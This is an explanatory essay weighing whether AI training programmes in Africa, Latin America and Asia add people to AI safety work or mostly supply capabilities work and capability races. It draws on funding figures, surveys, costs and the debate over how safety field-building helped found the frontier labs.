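# Do AI training programmes in lower-income countries improve safety or add to capability races?

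## The programmes and the question

AI training programmes in lower-income countries are degrees, summer schools, fellowships and short courses that teach people in Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia to build, study or govern artificial intelligence. Technology companies, charities and governments pay for them. Some aim to bring people into AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. Others teach AI in general and leave graduates to choose what to work on. Funders and critics disagree about whether this training adds staff to the teams that test and regulate AI or mostly supplies skilled workers to the companies and states competing to build more powerful systems.

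### Three kinds of training

A general AI programme teaches machine learning, in which computers learn patterns from data, with no particular focus on safety. A large example is the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African AI researchers and students. According to its *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026), 988 people came to its week in Kigali in August 2025, and local offshoots in 47 countries drew about 6,000 more. Its tutorials covered the foundations of machine learning, large language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Some of its workshops dealt with trustworthy AI, so questions of harm do come up. But the Indaba has a broader purpose, which its *Strengthening AI in Africa* describes as making Africans "active shapers and owners" of advances in AI.

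The African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) is a free one-year degree. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of postgraduate centres, launched it in September 2018 with money from Facebook and Google. It ran in Rwanda and Ghana before moving to Senegal, where AIMS Senegal's *African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)* records a first cohort of 39 students in January 2021.

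Technology companies are prominent funders of general programmes, and they are fairly open about wanting recruits for themselves and for the industry. Facebook's *African Masters in Machine Intelligence* (2018) announced $4 million for the degree, plus teaching by researchers from the company's own labs, as part of building "a more diverse talent pipeline". Facebook hoped that many graduates would go on to doctorates or to research labs "in Africa and beyond". It also gave a reason loosely related to safety, which was that algorithms pick up bias from the way people design and train them, and a wider range of designers should catch more of it. The AI lab Google DeepMind funds master's scholarships in countries including Brazil, Colombia, South Africa and Uganda, and IIE (2025), the institute that administers them, also cites a diverse talent pipeline. The Indaba's funders are more mixed,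 and include health charities and the British foreign ministry as well as technology companies.

A safety programme is training meant to lead people into AI safety research, assurance or governance. The ILINA Program in Kenya offers recent African graduates a seminar followed by mentored research on AI and global catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a world war or a severe pandemic. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the program's request to donors, proposed paying each fellow $12,000. AI Safety South Africa says its task is to develop talent in Southern Africa for "AI risk preparedness". Condor Camp began in Brazil, where it brings university students together for lectures, exercises and career coaching. It also held a seven-day camp in South Africa in November 2024.

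Charities worried about catastrophic risk pay for much of this training. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It gave Condor Camp a first grant of $301,197 (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2023) and a further $652,465 (Open Philanthropy, *Condor Camp*, 2024). Coefficient Giving invites projects that "help new talent get into work" on risks from transformative AI, and directs applicants seeking money for research to other funds (*Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*). This recruiting, training and connecting is known in the field as "field-building" or "capacity-building", as distinct from research.

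The programmes differ a good deal in what their money buys. The South African Condor Camp cost about $61,000 for 24 participants, or some $2,500 each. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* estimates that a place on a research fellowship in Cape Town costs around $20,500, nearly half of which is the fellow's stipend. The week-long camp can introduce a student to the subject and to people who work in it, but only the fellowship pays for enough time to do research.

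Governance training is for people who write or enforce rules, many of whom already work for a government. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, combines this training with research and with meetings between officials. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy* (2025) lists the non-profit's pilot course as a 12-week fellowship for junior researchers and government staff, starting in the Philippines and Indonesia. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in Cape Town offers African policymakers a curriculum in AI diplomacy.

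Governments fund some of these programmes, and their aims can include both safety and capability. British aid money pays for a UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund, which grew out of a visit to the UK by Kenyan policymakers in June 2024. The visit led to a recommendation that Kenya create an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. But in *UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund*, ACTS, the Kenyan partner, says the fund aims to "advance AI capabilities whilst prioritising safety, ethics, and inclusive development". A trainee from such a scheme could go on to write safety tests or a national plan for more AI industry, and either would fit the scheme's stated aim.

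### What "lower-income" covers

Lower-income countries here are those the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income by national income per person, excluding China. They differ widely in AI development. Agbeyangi and Lukose (2026), in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa*, contrast Lagos, Cape Town and Nairobi, which have busy AI communities, with Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where they call AI development "virtually non-existent". Some of the gap is in infrastructure. They count 64 data centres in South Africa, 28 in Nigeria and 19 in Kenya, while most African states have no modern one. About 92 per cent of Moroccans use the internet, compared with fewer than half of Nigerians. Africa as a whole produces less than 5 per cent of the world's AI research.

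India and Brazil are at the other end. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe India as building significant AI capabilities of its own, and list Bangalore and São Paulo among the world's emerging AI hubs, along with Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Johannesburg and Lagos. The difference affects what training can do. A new machine learning graduate in Bangalore has employers nearby, while one in N'Djamena will probably have to emigrate, work remotely or take up something else, however good the course was.

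China is a separate case because it already builds frontier AI, the most capable current models. Okolo and Raji describe it as the notable exception to a pattern in which computing power, data and expertise sit mostly in a few Western countries, and they report that it holds 69.7 per cent of AI patents. Someone who trains in Beijing can go straight to work at a leading frontier AI company. If China counted as a lower-income country, its figures would dwarf those of every other country in the group.

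### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work is research, engineering or policy work whose main aim is to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that others can rely on them. An auditor who checks whether a hospital's diagnostic software misses tumours in some groups of patients is doing assurance. So is a "red team", which deliberately attacks a system to find out how it can go wrong. The Cape Town hub teaches this method in workshops.

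Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful. Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, where staff design new architectures, improve training methods and run the computing clusters. In a capability race, companies or states hurry to build more powerful AI and are tempted to put less effort into safety, because a competitor can pull ahead while they test their systems.

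Many AI jobs involve neither safety work nor frontier development. Agbeyangi and Lukose point out that African AI start-ups typically do not develop foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which others build. They connect existing models to products for farming, finance or health. An engineer who adapts an existing model to detect crop disease makes AI more useful in one place but does little to advance the most capable systems. Governments often mean this kind of work when they speak of their "AI capabilities", and a country can do much more of it without adding to a capability race.

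The two definitions also overlap, because one depends on a person's aim and the other on the effect. Interpretability, the study of how a trained model works inside, is an example. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, and no programmer decided what each number would stand for. A researcher feeds the model chosen sentences, records the numbers and looks for a pattern that appears along with some concept, then alters those numbers and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. The researcher can use this method to search for a pattern that marks false answers and build an alarm that detects it, which is safety work. The same person can use the same software to find out why a model goes wrong partway through a long calculation and tell its engineers which part to redesign, which will make the next model stronger.

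Two Condor Camp alumni wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it at a university in Rio de Janeiro. Their students will learn a method that both a safety institute and a frontier lab would pay for. A programme's syllabus is therefore weak evidence of whether it improves safety or adds to capability races. Job titles can also mislead, since frontier labs employ interpretability researchers too.

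### From a course to a lower risk

A programme improves safety only if four things happen: it trains someone, that person takes a job in safety work and stays long enough to contribute, their work finds or fixes something that matters, and someone acts on that work in a way that lowers a risk. For example, a graduate might join a central bank, test the software that local lenders use to score borrowers, and find that it wrongly rejects people who apply in a minority language. The bank then makes the lenders correct it. The borrowers would be no better off if the bank had only filed the report, even though the graduate had been trained, taken the job and done good work.

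The second link is different for officials, who already have a job when the course starts. They need a post with some authority over AI and need to stay in it. A ministry that rotates its staff every two years can quickly lose the benefit of a 12-week fellowship.

Most published data cover only the training or, at best, the jobs that alumni take afterwards. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group, reports that it trained 40 learners in 2025 and that 22 finished. AMMI's website lists an acceptance rate of 6 per cent and a graduation rate of 91 per cent. AI Safety Asia (2026) says that it has "engaged" more than 2,000 governance professionals in 16 countries, which could include anyone who came to an event. Condor Camp reports that 4 per cent of its Brazilian alumni are in safety positions. The Indaba's organisers acknowledge that effects on careers and institutions have not "been systematically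 evidenced", and they plan to survey alumni at six and twelve months.

Some of the gaps in the evidence are understandable, because careers take years to develop and several of these programmes are young. A programme's effect on risk is hard to observe however old the programme is, because lower risk shows up mainly as harm that does not occur.

Even with a full record of jobs, we would not know how many the training caused. The counterfactual effect of a programme is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical camp of twenty students, five hold safety jobs two years later, and the camp can truthfully advertise all five. Three of them had been applying for fellowships before they heard of the camp and would have reached the same jobs without it, so the camp's effect is two people. If one of those two won the only opening at a research institute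 over an equally good candidate who then went into banking, the field gained only one person, because the institute would have filled the post anyway.

The same calculation applies to harm. Suppose the camp also led two students to build models at a frontier lab when they would otherwise have written software for an insurance company. Whether the camp did good overall then depends on the break-even ratio, which is the number of added capabilities workers whose harm would cancel the benefit of one added safety worker. This camp added two capabilities workers and one safety worker, so it did good on balance if the break-even ratio is ten, but harm if the ratio is one. In general, a programme does more good than harm when it adds fewer capabilities workers per added safety worker than the break-even ratio.

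Estimates of the counterfactual effect tend to depend on a guess about how much a programme changed people's chances of joining the field. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that does field-building itself, uses the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 people whom BlueDot has reached now work full time in the field. The guide credits BlueDot with nearly 100 careers if the courses made each of these people around 10 per cent more likely to join. Unlike the count of people, the 10 per cent is an assumption, and at 1 per cent the credit would fall to about ten careers.

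Condor Camp lists "no counterfactual impact" among the ways it might fail, and tries to avoid this by choosing students who are new to AI safety, though newcomers take longer to become employable in the field. Oversubscribed programmes could also track the applicants they reject. The Indaba had 2,974 applicants for about a thousand places in 2025, and comparing those who just got in with those who just missed would reveal more about its effect than any survey of alumni alone.

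Supporters of the training say it brings capable people into AI safety, assurance and policy work who would not otherwise have entered it, and that the field is so short of staff that each of them helps. Critics say that most of the skill and political enthusiasm the training creates ends up with those who are building more powerful AI. Others think the number of people trained matters less than who they are, because researchers and officials from lower-income countries will notice risks that people in San Francisco, London and Beijing neglect.

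## The case that training adds people to safety work

Supporters of safety training start by comparing a year spent doing safety work with a year spent persuading other people to do it. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, argues that many able people would do more good by recruiting. Bergal works on the field-building team at Coefficient Giving, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The essay therefore explains the reasoning behind much of the field's funding, but it is also a funder's defence of its own work.

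### The multiplier argument

Someone who can do safety research can nearly double their contribution by spending a little of their time bringing an equally talented friend into the field, if the friend stays for a whole career. Supporters call this the multiplier effect.

Invented figures show the argument's appeal. A researcher with 30 working years left spends one of them recruiting and brings in one colleague of equal ability. If each then works for 29 years, they do 58 years of safety work together, compared with 30 if she hadn't recruited. She gives up one year for a chance of gaining 29, so recruiting is worth trying if the chance of success is better than one in 29. If the colleague were only half as able, the chance would need to be twice as high.

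Bergal says the argument depends on how good the recruiter's own research would have been and how easy it is to recruit people of similar talent. An exceptional researcher may not be able to recruit anyone as good. Bergal has no rigorous way to compare research with recruiting, but thinks many of the people whom the UK AI Security Institute or Anthropic's safety teams would hire next could found or help lead a field-building organisation, and would achieve more there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, told Bergal that anyone able to do this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many of these potential hires could.

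The argument also holds only if recruits would not have joined anyway and their safety work is worth more than their previous work. One commenter on Bergal's essay asked why someone with long experience in public health should move into AI. Another replied that two doctors with that background now do exceptional work on AI risk. That may be true, but the multiplier calculation includes only the value of a recruit's safety work, not the value of the job they leave. This omission matters more in a country with few epidemiologists than in California.

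New recruits may also have too little time to become useful. Another commenter expects AI to outdo top human experts by 2028, and thinks that perhaps half of those who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. If human research is useful for only three more years, a recruit who arrives after one year has two left to contribute, so recruiting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least one in two, instead of one in 29. Someone replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. The commenter also accepted that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for teaching beginners technical research more than the case for training officials.

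Another reader, however, expects donors from Anthropic to make funding for AI safety much more plentiful, leaving a shortage of good people and projects to spend it on. If so, each additional recruit will become more valuable.

### The 2023 survey

Bergal's main evidence that recruiting works is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, which had run a similar one in 2020. It covered 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI labs and policy organisations. Coefficient Giving asked them to list, without prompting, the four things that had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came up most often, at 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20 per cent and effective altruism conferences at 12 per cent.

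The 60 per cent could be inflated, because the team gathered respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do field-building themselves, and because people who know a funder is asking may think first of what it funds. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says the team tries to correct for some of them when it uses the data. These biases probably do not explain the whole result. Even if half of those who named a funded programme did so only because of them, 30 per cent of respondents would still have credited one sincerely.

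A harder problem is that the survey sampled people who had already joined the field or were close to it. A student who went to a university group for a year and then took a job in a bank had almost no chance of being among the 329. The survey measures how many people in the field credit a programme, but a donor needs to know how many of a programme's participants join the field because of it.

People can truthfully name a programme among their top influences whether the field gained a whole career or only a few months of one. Bergal also collected career histories from people in the field, and says they are somewhat cherry-picked. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the AI testing organisation he founded, would not exist without MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, nearly took a job at a trading firm before spending a year on safety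 internships. But Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker, thinks that having friends at Oxford who worried about AI made her take the subject seriously perhaps six months sooner. Julian Hazell, another grantmaker, would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but credits a grant and a fellowship with getting him there much faster.

The results are weak evidence about training in lower-income countries. They mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, and Coefficient Giving did not design the survey to measure poorer countries. Few respondents named courses or research fellowships, the kind of programme that donors now pay for in Nairobi and Manila. Six people named MATS and five named the online AI safety course that many beginners took, compared with 82 who named a university group. MATS and the course were both young at the time, which may explain the low counts.

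Meeting people who already worked in the field was also decisive in many of the histories. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, was a doctoral student in Australia when a workshop brought him to Berkeley and introduced him to leading researchers and funders. A group in a city with no such professionals cannot offer those meetings unless it pays for travel. But its members are less likely to come across the field another way, so any results it achieves are more likely to be due to the group.

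### Ability that goes unused

Supporters add that able people in poorer countries are overlooked. WhiteBox Research, which teaches interpretability in Manila, told donors on Manifund in 2024 that Southeast Asia has about 700 million people and hardly any AI safety training, so much of its talent "remains untapped".

The best evidence for this comes from mathematics. Talent is hard to compare across countries because schools and exams differ and most records cover only people who have already succeeded. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) avoided these problems by using the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems for a score out of 42. They traced the doctorates, papers and citations in mathematics of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, then compared contestants who had the same score in the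 same year but came from countries with different income levels.

Contestants from low-income countries, the poorest of the World Bank's groups, went on to produce 34 per cent fewer papers than equal scorers from rich countries, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. They were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics and about half as likely to earn one from a top university. Agarwal and Gaule also found that each extra point in the olympiad went with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of a doctorate. Coming from a poor country therefore went with roughly the same loss as scoring 16 points lower. The gap in papers narrowed as countries got richer, to about 19 per cent for lower-middle-income countries and 8 per cent for upper-middle-income ones. (The World Bank counted China as middle-income in 2000, so the middle-income figures include it.)

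Agarwal and Gaule searched online for the medallists' current jobs and found no sign that those from poorer countries had more often gone into other academic subjects or visible posts in industry. They could not rule out that the missing mathematicians were doing equally useful work that leaves no trace on the internet.

Agarwal and Gaule also could not establish why the gap exists. Contestants from poor countries may have been less interested in mathematics and more interested in the university place a medal could win them. They may have trained harder, so that an equal score reflected less ability, though Agarwal and Gaule think it more likely that rich countries had better training. Weak universities or a lack of money could also explain the gap. A short course might help someone who lacks a mentor or a stipend, but not someone who never wanted to be a researcher.

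The study also leaves out everyone who never reached the olympiad. High-income countries had about 15 per cent of the world's population but supplied 48 per cent of the contestants and 64 per cent of the gold medallists. Agarwal and Gaule therefore treat their estimates as a lower bound on the effect of coming from a poor country.

The study concerns mathematicians who were teenagers decades ago, and its evidence that talent goes to waste does not show that AI safety courses can recover it. There is some sign that courses can attract mathematically talented people. The first WhiteBox cohort's 13 members, chosen from 53 applicants, included a winner from the international informatics olympiad and a couple of winners of international mathematics competitions.

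### Would the ablest have gone abroad anyway?

A sceptic can reply that people this good do not need a course in Manila, because foreign universities and employers will find them. If so, local training would get credit for careers that would have happened without it.

For *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) asked 610 olympiad contestants, most of them recent, where they had studied and where they would have liked to study. Of those from developing countries, 66 per cent wanted to study in the United States and 25 per cent did. Only 11 per cent wanted to stay in their own country, but 51 per cent did. Nearly half of these students therefore got abroad, as the sceptic expects, but almost as many wanted to leave and could not.

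Money seems to have been the main barrier. Among developing-country contestants who had not applied to American universities, 57 per cent said cost was a very important reason, while no more than 15 per cent said the same of the immigration climate. Agarwal and colleagues also offered hypothetical choices, such as Cambridge without funding or Imperial College with it. Students from developing countries chose the funded place 81 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for all respondents. The survey reached people through national olympiad organisers, some of whom did not pass it on, and naming a dream university did not commit respondents to going there. These weaknesses could shift the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap between the share who wanted to leave and the share who left.

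Work permission can be as much of an obstacle to joining a safety fellowship as money. Anthropic required its 2026 fellows to live in the United States, Britain or Canada and have permission to work there, and it did not sponsor visas. A graduate in Nairobi would have had to get that permission on her own. MATS helps with American visas and accepts some exceptional people remotely. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship on cooperative AI present their city as an option for researchers who face strict visa rules, and on Manifund they report more than 1,000 applicants for at most 15 places. The applicants came from all over the world, including Oxford and Stanford, so the number does not measure unmet demand in Africa.

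The objection is getting stronger for olympiad medallists. Agarwal and Gaule later founded the Global Talent Fund, which pays for gifted students to attend leading universities. XTX Markets (2026), a trading firm, has committed $40 million to the fund, which will pay for 150 scholarships and for olympiad training in dozens of countries. More than 80 per cent of the current scholars are at Oxford or Cambridge, and about a quarter of the olympiad's recent gold medallists have applied to the scheme or joined it. A safety course will add more people to safety work if it recruits those without medals, whom scholarship funds are unlikely to find.

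### What a place costs

Supporters also expect money to go further in poorer countries. WhiteBox chose Manila partly for its low cost of living, and the Cape Town organisers call their fellowship a cost-effective alternative to British and American centres.

Stipends in those centres vary widely. MATS will pay its early 2027 fellows $6,400 a month for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. LASR Labs, which runs a similar fellowship in London, offers £15,000 for 13 weeks. Pivotal Research, also in London, paid between £6,000 and £8,000 for nine weeks in early 2026. Anthropic pays $3,850 a week, which Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts at a little over $65,000 across four months.

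The stipend is only part of the cost. When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. WhiteBox asked for $136,240 to run for nine months and train one more cohort. It hoped ten people would finish, at about $13,600 per person who finished. Nearly all of this was for staff and running costs, since each fellow received only about $178.

| Programme | Place | Length | Paid to each fellow | Full cost per fellow |
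|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US, UK or Canada | 4 months | about $65,000 | – |
| MATS | Berkeley and London | 12 weeks | about $17,500, plus housing and meals | $40,800 (2026) |
| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000, plus food | – |
| Pivotal Research | London | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000, plus meals | – |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | Cape Town | 3 months | about $9,400, plus housing and meals | $20,500 |
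| ILINA | mostly remote | 8 months, part-time | $12,000 | – |
| WhiteBox | Manila | 5 months, part-time | about $178 | about $13,600 |

ILINA's $12,000 stipend is smaller than one in Berkeley, but it is for part-time work. The *Junior Research Fellowship* listing for 2026 asks for at least 20 hours a week of project work from August to November, after a seminar in the spring. At 20 hours a week, the stipend comes to about $34 per hour of project work, compared with about $36 for a MATS fellow working 40 hours a week. ILINA had advertised the fellowship at $5,000 before it asked on Manifund for funding to bring stipends in line with those of other AI risk fellowships. A grantmaker approved the request in about August 2026. A programme that wants to keep people who could earn more elsewhere may have to give up much of the saving on pay.

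The Cape Town programme and MATS are the closest match, since both run for about three months and provide housing and an office. A place in Cape Town costs half as much, partly because the programme spends only 2 per cent of its budget, or about $400 a fellow, on computing power. MATS now allows up to $16,000 a month in computing for technical projects. A fellow who used the full allowance would spend more on computing than the $40,800 that an entire MATS place cost for 2026. Cape Town's smaller computing budget limits what its fellows can study, though this matters less for governance research than for experiments on large models.

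A low cost per place is useful only if enough of the people trained go on to safety work. Cape Town costs half as much per place as MATS, so it spends less per added worker if its fellows are more than half as likely as MATS fellows to join the field because of the programme. WhiteBox's fellows are younger, averaging 21 in its first cohort, and most would need further training before anyone hired them. Its founders estimated a 65 per cent chance that, during the grant period, at least two more fellows would win a research place, job or grant they would not otherwise have got. If exactly two had done so, each would have cost about $68,000, and donors would have paid another $40,800 for a fellow who went on to MATS.

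## The case that training mainly supplies capabilities work

Critics think that training a fellow who never takes a safety job can be worse than a waste of money, because the skills and contacts that make someone employable in AI safety also make them employable at a frontier lab. The cost comparison above counts only the wasted money.

General AI programmes teach machine learning to people who then work for whoever hires them, and Facebook said it funded AMMI partly to widen the industry's supply of recruits. More surprisingly, safety programmes may also supply capabilities work, against their organisers' wishes. Renan Araujo raised that possibility in a 2023 essay, after working for a year on Condor Camp in Brazil and talking with dozens of people who ran similar projects in other lower-income countries.

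### How a safety programme could speed up AI

Araujo had met people from lower-income countries who found the arguments for AI safety convincing, moved abroad for fellowships and ended up doing capabilities research at labs. They may still have been worried about AI. For example, a student in Recife who takes AI safety seriously will find few safety jobs in Brazil, so she applies for a fellowship in Berkeley or London. The fellowship teaches her to run experiments on language models and introduces her to people who do this for a living. When it ends after three months, she needs a job, and labs have more jobs than non-profits do.

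Pay also draws people towards capabilities work. Araujo observed that young people in poorer countries more often help to pay their family's bills and feel they have few chances to succeed, so they can't put up with unstable work for long. Araujo was explaining why safety projects lost people after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had supported the field, but the same pressure would make a lab's salary hard to turn down. In a 2026 online debate, one safety researcher guessed that a capabilities job would pay ten times as much as their current one.

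Other participants never cared about safety and came because they liked AI. Araujo called them "bycatch" and recalled at least three conversations at an effective altruism conference with people who wanted to build AI apps. This is weaker evidence of harm, since apps built on existing models do little to advance frontier capabilities. A camp mostly wastes the places it gives such people, unless it leads some of them to a frontier lab.

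Araujo also worried about governments, and expected many developing countries to approach AI as a matter of keeping up. Brazilian presidents of both left and right have described environmental protection as a luxury for rich countries, and they could easily treat AI safety the same way. A field-builder who wants a minister's attention may therefore present safety as a way to close the gap with the leading countries. The minister can then try to close the gap by buying more computing power, and neglect safety. Araujo's example of this confusion was the British prime minister, who had recently mixed safety with capability in arguing for much faster AI development. The UK-Kenya AI Challenge Fund, which aims to advance capabilities while putting safety first, now uses similar language in a lower-income country.

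This evidence is all anecdotal. Araujo described the essay as a rough first draft and did not count how many people had gone to labs or into safety work. Araujo also did not want the programmes to stop, and recommended starting small (by training a few colleagues, for example), asking experienced people for criticism early, and approaching senior policymakers only after building a track record. But Araujo acknowledged that this advice could be wrong, since field-building might help capabilities more than safety, in which case it ought to pause. When a reader replied that the labs were by then advancing quickly anyway, Araujo agreed that the risk had shrunk but still thought it deserved care.

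People who run larger programmes acknowledge the risk. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) listed three criticisms of fast growth in the field, including that it encourages talent "that ends up furthering capabilities", and called the concerns "real and important".

### What the fellowships select for

Fewer fellows would drift into capabilities work if fellowships admitted only people who were deeply worried about AI. In late 2025 a critic who hires for Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, told MATS that half its fellows finished the programme unable to really explain why AI might threaten human survival. MATS staff said this was wrong. Someone who had attended two cohorts about two years apart thought it was somewhat true of the later one, but said most fellows in that cohort were very concerned.

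The two sides agreed that a growing number of MATS mentors choose fellows mainly for their ability to do research, usually in machine learning, and care less about whether they know the arguments over AI strategy. MATS sees this as an improvement because its fellows now spend more of their time on experiments. The critic thinks MATS increasingly picks the people labs most want to hire, and checks less carefully for the concern that might keep them out of capabilities work. The change also affects programmes in poorer countries, because a course in Manila that hopes to send graduates to MATS has a reason to teach whatever MATS selects for.

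In 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders of the field, surveyed 59 attendees before the event. One anonymous respondent put the complaint more bluntly, writing that most safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". The same person called this "fine", so the remark is milder than it sounds, and it is one person's opinion. The respondent mainly wanted more effort to recruit experienced people who could found organisations.

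The other answers do suggest that the field's leaders want something different from what many fellowships supply. When asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15 per cent of respondents chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Policy and governance ranked near the top, as did advocacy. Yet in memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that the field is short of talent more than money. A programme could therefore respond to a real shortage of people but train people with the wrong skills.

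### The founding of the labs

In the 2026 debate on Bergal's essay, a commenter wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of earlier efforts to get people working on catastrophic risk. The commenter thought that, if these companies are counted among the results, building up the field has probably done much more harm than good so far.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, gives the fullest account of how this might have happened. He recalls that Shane Legg gave talks on the risk from human-level AI before helping to found DeepMind. Dario Amodei was lead author of an early paper on safety problems, then led the work at OpenAI that produced GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models to study. Amodei and several colleagues later left to found Anthropic. According to *ea as a moloch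 nobody chose*, an essay on the effective altruism movement, Amodei said in 2022 that Anthropic should stay close to the state of the art, because some problems appear only in advanced models, but should not race ahead. Anthropic now makes some of the most capable models.

Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method. People compare several answers from a language model and choose the ones they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, saw the method as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. It also made language models far more useful. When OpenAI applied it to a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),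 people preferred that model's answers to those of one more than 100 times larger.

ChatGPT used the method and also grew out of an OpenAI project that let a model search the web. Several safety-minded researchers had joined that project hoping to make models more honest. Irving, meanwhile, had moved to DeepMind, where he pressed the company to build large language models and led its first use of human feedback on a chatbot. According to Ngo, the launch of ChatGPT then drew billions of dollars into AI.

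Christiano disputes part of this because he thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts that, since people preferred the smaller model in the comparison even though the larger one had been trained on good examples. The comparison supports Ngo on the quality of the answers, but it doesn't show whether a slightly worse ChatGPT would have attracted much less investment.

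People at the labs often defended their work by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. Ngo replies that the most likely replacement was another researcher who worried about AI and was making the same excuse. If so, the field's early recruits were harder to replace than they believed, and together they had a larger effect than their individual estimates would have suggested. Ngo is confident only that people who tend to achieve the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, and he does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

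Bergal replied in the debate that anyone who blames field-building for the labs should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. Bergal thought the world would be worse off without that movement, and doubted that the labs had brought powerful AI forward by enough to matter. On this view, slower AI development would have gained little useful time, and people would have understood the danger less during that time. Bergal expects any further acceleration from field-building to be much smaller than before, because so much money and talent now goes into AI for other reasons.

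Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, similarly argued that the people who worried early about AI get credit for a public record of trying to solve the problem for altruistic reasons, and that others now turn to them to make sense of it. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the labs, but he was much less reassuring than Bergal. He said it was "pretty plausible" that the overall effect had been strongly negative if the labs are included.

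Habryka prefers to judge programmes separately because he expects some to be extremely good and others extremely bad. His rough test is where a programme sends people. He objects to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and favours jobs that mainly reward helping others understand accurately what is happening. By that test, an interpretability course in Manila that leads to a lab looks worse than one that leads to an independent testing group, even if both teach the same lessons. A governance fellowship in Jakarta looks better than either if it helps officials understand AI, but not if their ministry rewards them for announcing new data centres.

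The history is a poor guide to what a course in Jakarta or Rio will do. Legg and Amodei were not graduates of student camps, and they acted when few people took human-level AI seriously and a few believers could start a company with little competition. A graduate who joins a lab today becomes one of thousands of employees. But the history shows that a few people can account for most of a movement's harm, so a programme with only one alumnus in capabilities work could still do great damage if that person becomes as influential as Amodei. A few people can also account for most of a movement's benefits, and nobody can identify these exceptional people at 21.

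### How to count a safety job at a lab

Much of the disagreement is over people who join a frontier lab to work on safety. A researcher who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI was trying to make AI safer and also made it more powerful. Supporters of fellowships usually count her as a success because of her intent, while critics may count her as a loss because of the effect of her work.

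Whether safety work at AI companies is counted as capabilities work can change a programme's record considerably. Hazell (2025) praised the returns on fellowships in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, asked what the talent was for. She approved of Horizon, a fellowship that places people in American policy jobs, but thought recruiting for Anthropic was bad and would not have been surprised if the overall return were negative. Michael Dickens, another commenter, said that 80 per cent of MATS alumni worked in safety, 10 per cent in capabilities and 27 per cent at AI companies of one kind or another. If all the capabilities workers are at those companies, then 17 in every 100 alumni do safety work there. Counting those 17 as capabilities workers lowers the ratio of safety to capabilities workers from eight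 to one to a little over two to one.

Dickens was nervous about the jobs at AI companies but still guessed that they did more good than harm. Hazell replied to Elmore that graduates also go to many places outside government and AI companies. That is true, but it does not show whether to count the graduates who go to Anthropic for or against the programmes.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that tools for inspecting and correcting a model also help engineers turn it into a product. It adds that researchers who look for dangerous abilities may give their colleagues ideas for building them. It also argues that safety staff will probably never catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world.

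Lab jobs can also make people reluctant to criticise the labs. Ngo admits he once downvoted a post about the field's failure to challenge AI companies, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He joined OpenAI partly for money and prestige, and says these motives made him too willing to believe its leaders. A group in Prague that studies how AI systems interact describes the same incentives outside the labs. In early 2023 its members had ideas for getting more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down intermediate steps, but decided not to publish them. One member says the group got almost no credit for this and struggled for some years to keep people and raise money, whereas pursuing the ideas would probably have made it larger and better known.

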